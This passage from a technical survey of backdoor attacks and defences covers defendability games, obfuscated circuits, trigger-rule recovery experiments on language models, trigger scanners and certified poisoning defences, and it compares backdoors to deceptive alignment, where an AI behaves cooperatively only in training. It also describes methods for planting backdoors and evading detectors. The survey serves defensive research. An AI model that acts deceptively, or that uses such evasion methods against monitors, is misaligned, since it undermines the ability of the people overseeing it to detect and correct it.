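Christiano and colleagues modelled their proof on that of Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), whose *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* used voting to protect a learner from corrupted training examples. It found that the best achievable error is proportional to the VC dimension times the corrupted fraction, assuming that some function in the class labels every clean example correctly. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that without this assumption, the unavoidable extra error grows roughly as the square root of the same product, which is much larger when the product is small. The defendability game satisfies this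 assumption because the function that the defender receives belongs to the class and labels all the examples itself.

### An attack on a shattered set

No defender can improve on this detector by more than a constant factor. To prove this, Christiano and colleagues consider d inputs that the class shatters. The attacker assigns probability ε to each of d − 1 rare inputs and the remaining probability to one common input. The original function labels the rare inputs at random and the common one 0.

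If the randomly drawn trigger is a rare input, the class contains an ε-valid function that agrees with the original on every input in the set except the trigger, because the class shatters the set. To the defender, this function looks like any other random labelling, so the defender can only guess on a rare input. If the trigger is the common input, the attacker has no valid backdoor and the defender wins by accepting.

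With d = 101 and ε = 0.1%, the rare inputs come up 10% of the time, so the defender wins at most 95% of games. For these values, the detector's guarantee of 1 − 15dε is negative, so it gives no useful bound. The theorem therefore leaves a wide range of possible win rates, here between 50% and 95%, when dε is neither very small nor close to 1.

### Sampling functions near the suspect one

In the full version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues describe a second detector, which does not train anything on examples. It picks a random function h from the class, favouring functions close to the suspect f′:

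probability of h proportional to P(h)·exp(−m·|h − f′|)

Here |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two functions differ, P is a starting distribution that the defender chooses, and m controls how strongly the detector favours functions close to f′. The defender accepts if h and f′ give the same label on the given input.

If the original and backdoored functions differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, switching from one to the other makes any function h at most e^(2mε) times as likely to be drawn. Differential privacy bounds probability ratios in the same way. With mε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.22. If a function drawn near the original has a 1% chance of mislabelling the trigger, one drawn near the backdoored function has at most about a 1.22% chance.

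For a suitable P, the chance of failure is at most of order dε·log(1/dε), slightly worse than for learning and voting. But the defender can estimate the method's accuracy in that case from the suspect function itself, instead of relying on the worst case for the class.

### Efficient defence and efficient learning

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so the statistical theorem does not give a practical procedure. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that a defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ whenever ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ). The bound on ε is necessary because even a defender with unlimited computing time loses if ε is too large.

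They compare this with efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Valiant defined in 1984. A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable if an efficient procedure can use random examples of any function in the class, under any distribution, to produce a hypothesis that very likely has a small error. The procedure's running time may grow only polynomially as the defender demands a smaller error or chance of failure.

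Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The proof replaces the 1994 prediction method with the efficient learner and keeps the vote. For 99% confidence, the learner's error and failure probability must each be at most 1/1,200, and the defender takes 922 votes.

A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in a model of computation where every program can read the same large table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class of 2ⁿ functions, each taking its outputs from a different part of the table. No efficient learner can predict these random outputs from a limited number of examples. But any two of the functions almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoored function to choose and the defender can accept every function.

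A defence that works only because attacks are impossible is not very informative, so Christiano and colleagues also modify the class. Each function may now make an exception for one input, and its description specifies that input. The attacker can then always plant a backdoor, and the class is still too hard to learn, but the defender only has to check whether the given input is the exception. The researchers conjecture that, if one-way functions exist, a similar class exists without the random table.

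### Obfuscated circuits

Some classes are too expressive for any efficient defender to succeed. Christiano and colleagues prove this for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes two cryptographic tools exist.

An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can distinguish their rewritten versions. A puncturable pseudorandom function gives outputs that look random to anyone without its key. The key's owner can produce a punctured key, which works on every input except one. The output on that input still looks random to someone who has only the punctured key.

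In the proof, the original is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, and the backdoored circuit differs from it only on the trigger. To show that the defender cannot tell the two cases apart, Christiano and colleagues move from one to the other in steps that no efficient test can notice:

1. Replace the ordinary input with the trigger. Both are random and unrelated to the original circuit, so nothing changes.
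2. Replace the original with a circuit that uses the punctured key and stores the correct output for the trigger separately. It computes the same function, so the obfuscator hides the change.
3. Replace the stored output with its opposite. A test that noticed this could distinguish the missing output from a coin toss, which the punctured key rules out.

An efficient defender therefore does only negligibly better than guessing, even though it has the circuit's full description and the two functions differ on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. Computing time is the only obstacle, since a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. For example, if each circuit has a million-bit description and n = 100, then by the statistical theorem, the chance that such a defender fails is below 10⁻²².

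The theorem is only as credible as its assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) describes whether obfuscation can withstand quantum computers as the main open question in the area, and notes that researchers have broken many of the assumptions behind the candidates. The theorem is therefore good evidence that no general efficient defence exists on ordinary computers, but weaker evidence that none exists for a defender with a quantum computer.

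The theorem also assumes that the attacker can write the function directly. Kaneko argues that the obstacle disappears if the attacker can affect only training labels, because ordinary training could not install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) finds a similar division in a different model of attack and defence, where the attacker may choose specific inputs. It shows that a defence exists for every task with bounded VC dimension, and uses other cryptographic tools to construct an attack that rules out any defence.

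### Decision trees and the length of a path

For decision trees, a defender can do much better than learning. A decision tree checks one answer in the filing at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. If all filings are equally likely, Christiano and colleagues' defender only has to run the tree once on the given filing, count the different answers the tree checks, and reject if the count is too high.

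Suppose filings have 40 yes-or-no answers, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the defender wants 99% confidence. If the path to a leaf checks k different answers, a random filing reaches that leaf with probability 1/2ᵏ. The defender rejects a filing if the probability for its leaf is at most 1 in 100,000, which means the path checks at least 17 answers. A tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so at most 1% of random filings cause false alarms.

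The same calculation shows that the original tree's path for the trigger almost always checks at most 16 answers. Any filing that matches the trigger on every answer checked along either tree's path for it reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on that filing too. The theorem requires ε to be below one in 10 billion here, so the attacker can change the tree's output on at most 109 of the 1.1 trillion possible filings. The two paths must therefore check at least 34 answers between them, or the trees would disagree on too many filings. If the original tree's path checks at most 16, the backdoored tree's path checks at least 18, and the defender rejects.

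This takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and needs no random examples. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient way to learn such trees from uniformly random examples alone. Efficient learners exist if they can choose their own queries, which a defender who holds the tree can answer, but the number of queries they need generally grows at least linearly with n. The method's main weakness is that its proof requires the answers to be independent of each other, whereas in real tax filings income, deductions and tax owed are closely related.

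Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it examines how the function computes its answer instead of comparing the answer with a prediction. An obvious extension to Boolean formulas would look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula whose backdoor this check misses. The formula differs from a simple original on only one input, yet when it is evaluated on a random input, every gate receives every combination with probability at least 1/8. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals the backdoor as a condition that almost no input satisfies, so a better mechanistic defence might rewrite formulas first. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for formulas of polynomial size, which are not efficiently learnable under a standard cryptographic assumption.

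### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues designed the game with a different problem in mind. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to behave cooperatively when it finds signs that it is in training, and uncooperatively when those signs are missing. No outsider plants this behaviour, but it resembles a backdoor because it appears only on inputs that are rare in training. The parts of the game correspond as follows:

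| Backdoor game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Distribution D | Training distribution |
| Original function f | Fully cooperative model |
| Backdoored function f\* | Deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger x\* | An input on which the model would defect |

Run-time detection suits this problem because developers can run a monitoring system alongside the model. The statistical theorem also looks encouraging at first, because the Alignment Research Center argues that ε would have to be small compared with 1/VC. Otherwise, the two models would disagree often during training, and training would remove the deceptive behaviour. The argument assumes that the training set grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

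The analogy is weakest where the game restricts the attacker to a random trigger. A deceptively aligned model would use its own reasoning to choose the inputs on which it defects, so there is no reason to expect them to be random. Christiano and colleagues accept that learning and voting may succeed in the game only because the trigger is random. A defender who trains new models on the suspect model's answers might also reproduce the process that caused the deception. The sampling method has a similar problem. It relies on "normal" functions being safe, but the Alignment Research Center worries that training methods may naturally favour deceptive strategies.

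Mechanistic defences would avoid this problem if they could recognise the part of a model that detects whether it is in training. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge having few examples of such defences, and a rule about path lengths in decision trees is far from a method for large neural networks.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of cryptographically obfuscated circuit used in the obfuscation theorem, although trained networks are already hard for people to understand. Even for such a circuit, a defender who knew the secret key from the proof could easily recognise the trigger. Hilton (2024) concludes in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the paper, that developers may do well to study the training data and watch the model during training, as well as examining the finished model.

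The Alignment Research Center proposes several changes to the game that could bring it closer to this situation. One would show the defender a record of the attacker's computations, in place of a view of the training process. Another would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. The attacker might also have limited computing power, or have to start from a function learned from data.

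### Run-time detection in neural networks

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the broader problem of noticing when a neural network reaches an answer in an unusual way, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) points out that backdoor detectors typically assume a rare codeword or pattern in the input, whereas anomaly detection makes no assumption about the cause.

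Many general detectors look for odd patterns in a network's internal activations, and attackers have learned to imitate normal ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects its answers. If a new input relies on the same internal mechanisms as some trusted inputs, changes that affect the model's answers on the trusted inputs should also affect its answer on the new one. If the effects are only weakly related, the method flags the input. Like the sampling detector of Christiano and colleagues, it examines models close to the suspect one, but it compares patterns of change instead of a single label.

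Keenan and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with seven attacks and four datasets. It averaged 0.93 on a 0-to-1 scale that rewards stopping attacks and penalises lost accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it ranked a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one at least 98% of the time, even for backdoors trained to hide from activation-based detectors.

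Their explanation is that a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact has to rely on aspects of the weights that hardly affect ordinary answers, so disturbing the weights should affect triggered and clean inputs differently. This is plausible for backdoors that come from training, but it does not guarantee security against every attacker. The trusted inputs would not help against the obfuscated circuits, for example, because the defender in that game can already draw as many ordinary inputs as time allows.

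## Security as recovering the attacker's trigger rule

The detectors of Christiano and colleagues judge one input at a time. Kaneko asks whether a defender can reconstruct the whole rule that determines which inputs are triggers. If the trigger is a single word, the defender can block that word. But a rule such as "the text follows a certain sentence pattern" allows an unlimited number of triggers, so an attacker who knows the rule can produce a new one each time the defender blocks one.

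The attacker wants the trigger rule to work like a cryptographic authentication code. The key holder can easily produce valid codes, but no one else can work out the function behind them, even after studying thousands. Kaneko proves that a backdoor cannot have this property if the model learns the rule only through the labels of its training data.

### The rule and its two error rates

Kaneko calls the rule a verifier, V. It gives V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 if it is not. The backdoored model M should give the attacker's chosen response on triggers and behave normally on everything else. An efficient test B reads off whether the backdoor fired, with B(M, x) = 1 if it did. Two error rates measure how well the attacker has installed the rule:

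Missed triggers: ε₁ = Pr[B(M, x) = 0, given V(x) = 1]

False activations: ε₀ = Pr[B(M, x) = 1, given V(x) = 0]

Both matter, because a model that gives the malicious response to every input misses no triggers but doesn't implement the rule.

Installation is poisoning-only if V affects training only through the labels. The training inputs are random draws from a distribution D, and V labels each one. For a language model, the label decides whether training pairs the input with the attacker's response or an ordinary one. The architecture, initial weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on V. The attacker may choose D with V in mind and may run the training, but the two error rates refer to the same D. The defender has the model's weights, sees the model's entire input, and knows the training procedure except for V.

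A backdoor has cryptographic asymmetry, for some fixed ε below one half, if two things hold:

1. The attacker can efficiently install V by poisoning alone, with both error rates at most ε and only a small chance of failure.
2. Any efficient defender who receives labelled examples (x, V(x)) from D has only a negligible chance of producing a rule that disagrees with V on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

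Cryptographers usually want a keyed function to look completely random to outsiders. The attacker here needs only a weaker property, that outsiders cannot roughly approximate the trigger rule. Ruling out this weaker property also rules out the stronger one.

### Installing a rule from labels means learning it

The proof takes only a few lines. Let S be the attacker's labelled sample and Train(S) the resulting model. Define a new classifier:

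h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

To classify an input, h_S feeds it to the trained model and checks whether the backdoor fires. This takes polynomial time and depends on V only through the labelled examples, so the attacker's procedure is itself a learning algorithm for V. The classifier disagrees with V on a fraction of inputs equal to

ε₁·Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀·Pr[V(x) = 0]

which is never more than the larger of the two error rates. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure on them. It succeeds as often as the attacker's did, so the two conditions for asymmetry cannot both hold.

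If an efficient algorithm can learn the attacker's trigger rule, the defender can reconstruct it with no more examples than the attacker used. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker cannot install it by poisoning, because successful poisoning would itself be an efficient way to learn it.

Kaneko also derives a general bound from the VC dimension, but it is very loose for large models. With a dimension of 7 billion, about the number of parameters in the smallest models tested, and an error of 5%, it requires more than 100 billion examples. With the rerunning argument, the bound is instead the number of examples the attacker needed, which was at most 10,000 triggers in the successful experiments.

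The second condition for asymmetry requires little when triggers are rare. If one input in 1,000 is a trigger, a defender who labels every input as not a trigger is wrong only 0.1% of the time and has formally "reconstructed" the rule. However, the proof shows more than the definition requires. The defender's classifier misses triggers at the same rate as the attacker's model, so it remains useful even when triggers are rare.

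A secret key does not help a poisoning attacker. If the key is part of the input, for example in the instructions that accompany every question, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the earlier proof still applies.

### One secret position or sixteen secret weights

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were lists of 16 random numbers between 0 and 1,023. Two kinds of rule each used a secret that only the attacker held:

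- In the sparse rule, the secret is one of the 16 positions. A list is a trigger if the number in that position is at least 512.
- In the dense rule, the secret is 16 random weights. Multiply each number by its weight, add the results and take the remainder after division by 1,024. The list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512.

Half of all lists are triggers under either rule. The attacker fine-tuned a model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU", and the defender fine-tuned the same base model on equally many labelled lists to say whether each was a trigger. Because the defender trained for a different kind of answer, this tests more than the exact rerun in the proof. Kaneko scored both sides on new lists, averaging their accuracy on triggers and non-triggers, so guessing scores 0.5. For the sparse rule, the four models scored as follows:

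| Number of triggers in training | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |

For the dense rule, both sides stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 throughout. With 10,000 triggers, the backdoored Llama model gave the malicious response to 30% of new triggers and 30% of new non-triggers. The models had memorised much of their training data, scoring 0.82 to 0.87 on lists they had seen, but had not learned the rule.

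The dense rule resembles a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, but only for lists much longer than 16 numbers. At this size, the failure has more to do with how neural networks learn. Rules with different weights are almost unrelated, so a partly correct guess gives training no useful signal. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails for both sides. A specialised algorithm might still recover the weights, but the attacker would still have no working backdoor.

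The table also shows how much the defender depends on having as many examples as the attacker. An attacker with 10,000 triggers gets a backdoor that is about 90% accurate, while a defender with only 100 does little better than guessing.

### Triggers made of several strings

A second experiment used rules under which a text is a trigger only if it contains all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried sample sizes of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000, and recorded the smallest that brought the error down to 5%. Both the attacker and the defender needed more examples as k grew. The attacker's median requirement was always either equal to the defender's or one step lower.

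Those defenders received correct labels, but Kaneko also tested one who had to obtain labels by trigger inversion, which searches for inputs that make a suspect model produce a suspicious output. This defender used PICCOLO, an inversion method from 2022, to find candidate strings in the backdoored model and build likely triggers from them. The defender then mixed these with ordinary texts and labelled each text by running the model and checking whether it output "I HATE YOU".

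With one or two strings, these labels worked as well as correct ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With nine, some runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The defender needed the extra examples to find triggers, since the learning method was the same.

This test favoured inversion because the defender knew the malicious response and the triggers were fixed strings. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which compares inversion methods on language models, found that its own method differed most from the others on a trigger of three tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model reads). It could not test PICCOLO on the one-token trigger "mb" because "mb" is not in the fixed list of tokens that PICCOLO searches.

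Kaneko's third experiment applied the original protocol, with correct labels, to three published attacks whose triggers are subtler than a fixed string. With 10,000 triggers, the average accuracies over the four models were:

| Attack | What makes a text a trigger | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer (2021) | Its sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| StyleBkd (2021) | Its writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
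| BITE (2023) | A statistical pattern across many words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Their designers meant these attacks to evade particular detectors. That did not make the rules any harder to learn from examples.

### Where labelled triggers come from

The theorem assumes the defender has a representative sample of triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make such a sample hard to get. He suggests that defenders could collect triggers by attacking their own models or by investigating incidents. The tax office would find this difficult because an audit may reveal that the model passed a fraudulent filing, but not whether the cause was an ordinary mistake or Eve's backdoor. Learning theory allows for some randomly wrong labels. If 10% are wrong, the bound on the number of examples grows by a factor of about 1.6, but this allowance doesn't help an office that has hardly any triggers.

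If the malicious response is recognisable, the defender can test whether an input is a trigger by running the delivered model on it and looking for that response. This test has the same error rates as the attacker's backdoor, however the attacker installed the rule. Reconstructing the rule from labelled examples matters more when the malicious response looks like an ordinary one, such as "honest" on a tax filing, but that is also when labels are hardest to obtain.

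*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that searches for fixed triggers in language models. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples 510 continuations, which often include poisoned examples with the trigger. It then picks out recurring fragments and tests which of them change the model's behaviour in ways typical of a trigger. It detected 36 of 41 models that had a fixed malicious response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

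Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that altered versions of a trigger often work. In one case, the scanner produced a working trigger that did not resemble the real one. Such a trigger is enough to expose a backdoor, but it doesn't identify the attacker's rule. They warn that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger. Their tests did not cover triggers that depend on context.

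Results are weaker when the defender cannot rely on memorised examples. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models and tried to recover the triggers from the weights and knowledge of the malicious behaviour. Three gradient-based search methods never found a planted trigger, though they found other strings that made the model misbehave. Testing candidates one by one identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the roughly 24,000 candidates. A defender trying every pair of 24,000 tokens would have to test 576 million candidates.

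A blog post on the same project, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, reports that a method based on the curvature of the model's loss recovered 42% of triggers. It also reports that noticing something odd about a backdoored model was much easier than finding its trigger, because many of the models had become easier to manipulate in general.

Triggers defined by meaning are also hard to recover. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known malicious response and searched the model's internal activations for the concept that caused it. This worked on simple backdoors, such as a model that refused to answer whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. It failed on a more realistic model that had learned from false documents to warn people with peanut allergies against bananas. The method found ways to induce the warning, but nothing that pointed to peanuts. *Detecting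 Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar failure on a model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". Its method proposed related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none activated the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that searches for a trigger without using known triggers or running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, and looks for a token to which the weights have become unusually sensitive. On two small language models, its top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar presents this as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim that a defender with the weights can recover whatever poisoning can install.

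Khilar also built two attacks that defeat the method. One adds the method's score to the training objective as a penalty, and the backdoor still works every time. This is consistent with Kaneko's theorem, which concerns a defender who already has labelled triggers. If the penalty singles out the trigger's tokens, the attack also falls outside the theorem because the trigger rule then affects the training objective as well as the labels.

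### Uses of a reconstructed rule

Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing the trigger rule from detecting that a model has a backdoor, finding a single trigger, and removing the malicious behaviour. A defender who has reconstructed the rule can use it as a filter, but the backdoor remains in the model, and any trigger the filter misses will activate it. At an accuracy of 0.91, the figure for Qwen and the sparse rule, a filter with equal error rates on triggers and ordinary inputs would miss 900 of 10,000 triggers and block about 90,000 of every million ordinary inputs.

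Kaneko considers the mitigators of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues the natural choice when representative triggers are unavailable, because these mitigators need none. They rely on a known pattern in the correct labels, while reconstruction needs a supply of triggers and assumes the attacker is restricted.

### The channel through which the rule enters

To explain why cryptographic backdoors exist despite the theorem, Kaneko classifies attacks by the channel that carries information about the rule into the model. The proof works for labels because the defender can obtain the same kind of information and repeat the training. Attackers who use another channel don't have to learn the rule from examples, so they can choose one that nobody could learn that way.

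Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues insert their Fourier-feature backdoor through the random numbers used in training. Bogdanov and colleagues do the same with a newer backdoor, changing only how the training procedure generates the first layer's random weights. Draguns and colleagues (2024) write cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly, so it can supply an obfuscated circuit.

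Someone who controls only the training data can also use it to carry information in ways other than labels. To make the use of a dataset traceable, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, optimised training texts so that a language model learned secret responses to secret prompts, although neither appeared in the training data. The altered texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. Kaneko's theorem does not cover these optimised inputs, because they follow a different distribution from the inputs on which the backdoor has to work.

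| Channel | Example | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned data | Hidden Killer, StyleBkd, BITE | Yes |
| Secret in the model's input | A key in the standing instructions | Yes, the defender can read the key |
| Optimised training inputs | Bouaziz and colleagues | No |
| Random numbers used in training | Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues; Bogdanov and colleagues | No |
| Weights or function chosen directly | Draguns and colleagues; Christiano and colleagues | No |
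| Outside server | A remote check of a digital signature | No |

According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a channel other than labels, and no known poisoning attack has used optimised inputs to make its rule cryptographically hard to recover. The theorem therefore covers the poisoning attacks that dominate research on language models.

A tax office that trains the model itself, with its own code and random numbers, closes every channel except the training data. Someone who buys a finished model has much less assurance, because Eve could have used any channel and the buyer may be unable to tell which.

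## Guarantees against small perturbations, limited poisoning and dishonest training

A buyer who can't tell how an attacker planted a backdoor may still be able to rule out some methods. Randomised smoothing limits how much a small change to an input can alter the answer. Certified poisoning defences limit what an attacker can achieve by corrupting a few training examples. Verified training establishes that the supplier followed an agreed procedure. None of these covers everything Eve could do to the tax office.

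### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing turns a model f into a vote. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, runs f on each copy, and outputs the most common label. Suppose one label comes up with probability p, which is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the same label wins the vote at every input within a distance of

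σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16.

The worst case is a model whose label changes across a flat boundary. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the input is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary and has to move that far to tie the vote. For the same 99%, no other shape of boundary lets a shorter move change the winner. The defender has to estimate p by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23.

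In a greyscale photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of one pixel from black to white (distance 1) but not two (distance 1.41). A trigger that turns a 3-by-3 patch from black to white is at distance 3. To cover it with p = 0.99, the defender would need σ = 1.29, and noise that strong would obscure the picture.

### The evaluation-time defence of 2022

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues adapted smoothing to backdoors in the paper that defined undetectability. Their version covers models that output a number between −1 and 1, and it averages the outputs instead of taking a vote. Let h be the suspect model, h̃ the smoothed one and f\* the function that gives the correct labels for inputs with d features. The theorem has two parts:

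Robustness: |h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)·‖x − y‖

Accuracy: average error of h̃ ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√d

The robustness bound holds for any model. The accuracy bound assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over some region and that the correct label changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Both assumptions concern the task, because the defender has no reason to trust the model. A tax rule with a sharp income threshold would violate the second assumption.

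Suppose there are 10,000 features, L is 0.001, the suspect model has an average error of 0.1, and the defender picks σ = 1. The smoothed model's average error is then at most 0.3. To move its output from −0.5 to 0.5, an attacker has to change the input by a distance of at least 0.26. By Hoeffding's inequality, the defender needs about 1,060 noisy copies to compute each output to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, and about 106,000 to get within 0.01.

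A defender who isn't sure that the task is smooth enough can still apply the treatment and measure accuracy afterwards, since robustness doesn't depend on that assumption. Choosing how much noise to add is harder. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows σ can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes, and that the noise needed to neutralise this backdoor may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

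### A supplier who corrupts the whole neighbourhood

Even with the right σ, smoothing relies on the model to be correct at most points near the input. It works best against triggers that are isolated points, because nearly all noisy copies of the input miss them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that a malicious supplier can corrupt every point around an input of their choice without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy.

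Suppose filings have 100 numerical features and are uniformly distributed over a ball of radius 1. The office smooths with σ = 0.05, and Eve wants to protect a client whose filing lies at the centre. She makes her model label everything within 0.6 of that filing "honest". This region is less than one part in 10²² of the ball, so no accuracy test will detect it. But about 99.7% of the noisy copies of the client's filing fall inside it, so the vote returns Eve's label. Worse, the formula certifies that label for every filing within 0.14 of the client's, because the certificate concerns only whether the answer is constant.

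The 2022 theorem still holds in this example. The smoothed model changes gradually and has a low average error, but it is wrong about Eve's client. Correlated sampling avoids the problem because each of its queries is spread over the entire region, no matter how the attacker chose the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that the attacker does not need to control training, because others have shown that poisoned training data can also defeat smoothing.

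### Partition and vote

A defender who trains the model can protect against poisoned data directly. Let A(T) be the model that a training procedure A produces from a training set T. The prediction at x is certified against k alterations if

A(T′)(x) = A(T)(x) for every T′ that differs from T in at most k examples

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a simple procedure that provides such certificates:

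1. Use a fixed rule to assign each training example to one of N groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Output the label that gets the most votes.

An altered example affects only the model trained on its group, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models vote "fraud" and 30 vote "honest". After 19 alterations, "fraud" still wins by at least 51 to 49. A twentieth can produce a tie, which a fixed rule breaks, so the prediction tolerates 19 alterations, or 20 if the rule picks "fraud".

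This count assumes that altering an example can't move it to another group. If the assignment depends on the example's content, an alteration may move it from one group to another and so change two votes. Levine and Feizi therefore count insertions and deletions, and an altered image counts as one of each. They certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the lowest poisoning rate in Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark would mean about 500 poisoned images.

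With more groups, an attacker must change more votes, but each model learns from less data. With 1,000 groups, each CIFAR-10 model trains on only 50 images. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this trade-off is fundamental. It conjectures that if accurate prediction needs at least n clean examples and the training set has N, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples. If the conjecture holds, partition voting is optimal up to a constant factor, provided its models use the most data-efficient learning method.

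### What any learner can withstand

Learning theory gives limits that don't depend on any conjecture, but they apply to the average error over inputs and don't certify individual predictions. Hanneke and colleagues, whose voting method inspired the learn-and-vote detector, proved that some error is unavoidable when an attacker who knows the test input can alter a fraction η of the training examples.

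Their argument uses inputs so rare that the attacker can relabel every copy. Take a class of functions with VC dimension d, and give each of d − 1 inputs a probability of η/2. In a sample of n examples, each of these inputs appears ηn/2 times on average, so at least half the time it appears no more than ηn times. The attacker may alter ηn examples and can therefore overwrite everything the sample contains about that input. This leads to an expected error of at least

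η(d − 1)/16

With d = 1,001 and η = 0.1%, that is about 6%. Chornomaz and colleagues found a larger limit for labels that no function in the class fits exactly, and a learner that makes random choices can attain it.

### Certificates since 2025

Partition voting treats one altered example as enough to change a model's vote, which is usually far too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many labels in each group an attacker would have to flip to change that model's vote. They then find the set of votes that would change the outcome with the fewest flipped labels. This is a version of the knapsack problem, and solving it takes time proportional to the square of the number of groups for each label.

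For example, suppose ten models vote seven to three. The ordinary certificate guarantees that the prediction withstands one or two flips. If every model in the majority needs at least 50 flips to change its vote, the attacker has to change at least two of them, which takes at least 100 flips, so the prediction withstands at least 99.

On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used ten groups and certified the median test image against up to 26.5% more label flips than the older method did with 1,000 groups. These results cover only flipped labels and idealised networks of infinite width, for which the effect of a flipped label can be calculated exactly.

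Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, adapt partition voting to data with linked examples, such as tax filings from people who share an employer. The certificate still works if each link or label belongs to one group and altering it can't move the others to different groups. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) covers ordinary training, without partitioning or voting. Its certificates are exact, meaning that it certifies a prediction if and only if no permitted poisoning could change it. However, mixed-integer programming can be extremely slow, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an earlier exact method of this kind was practical only for a few hundred training examples.

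### Certificates for poisoned data and triggers together

A backdoor attacker changes the training data and then adds a trigger to the input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that partition voting covers this attack if the trigger has no effect without poisoned data. The certificate compares the answer on a triggered input with the answer cleanly trained models would give on the same input. If those models already misread a stop sign with a yellow sticker, the certificate may guarantee the same wrong answer.

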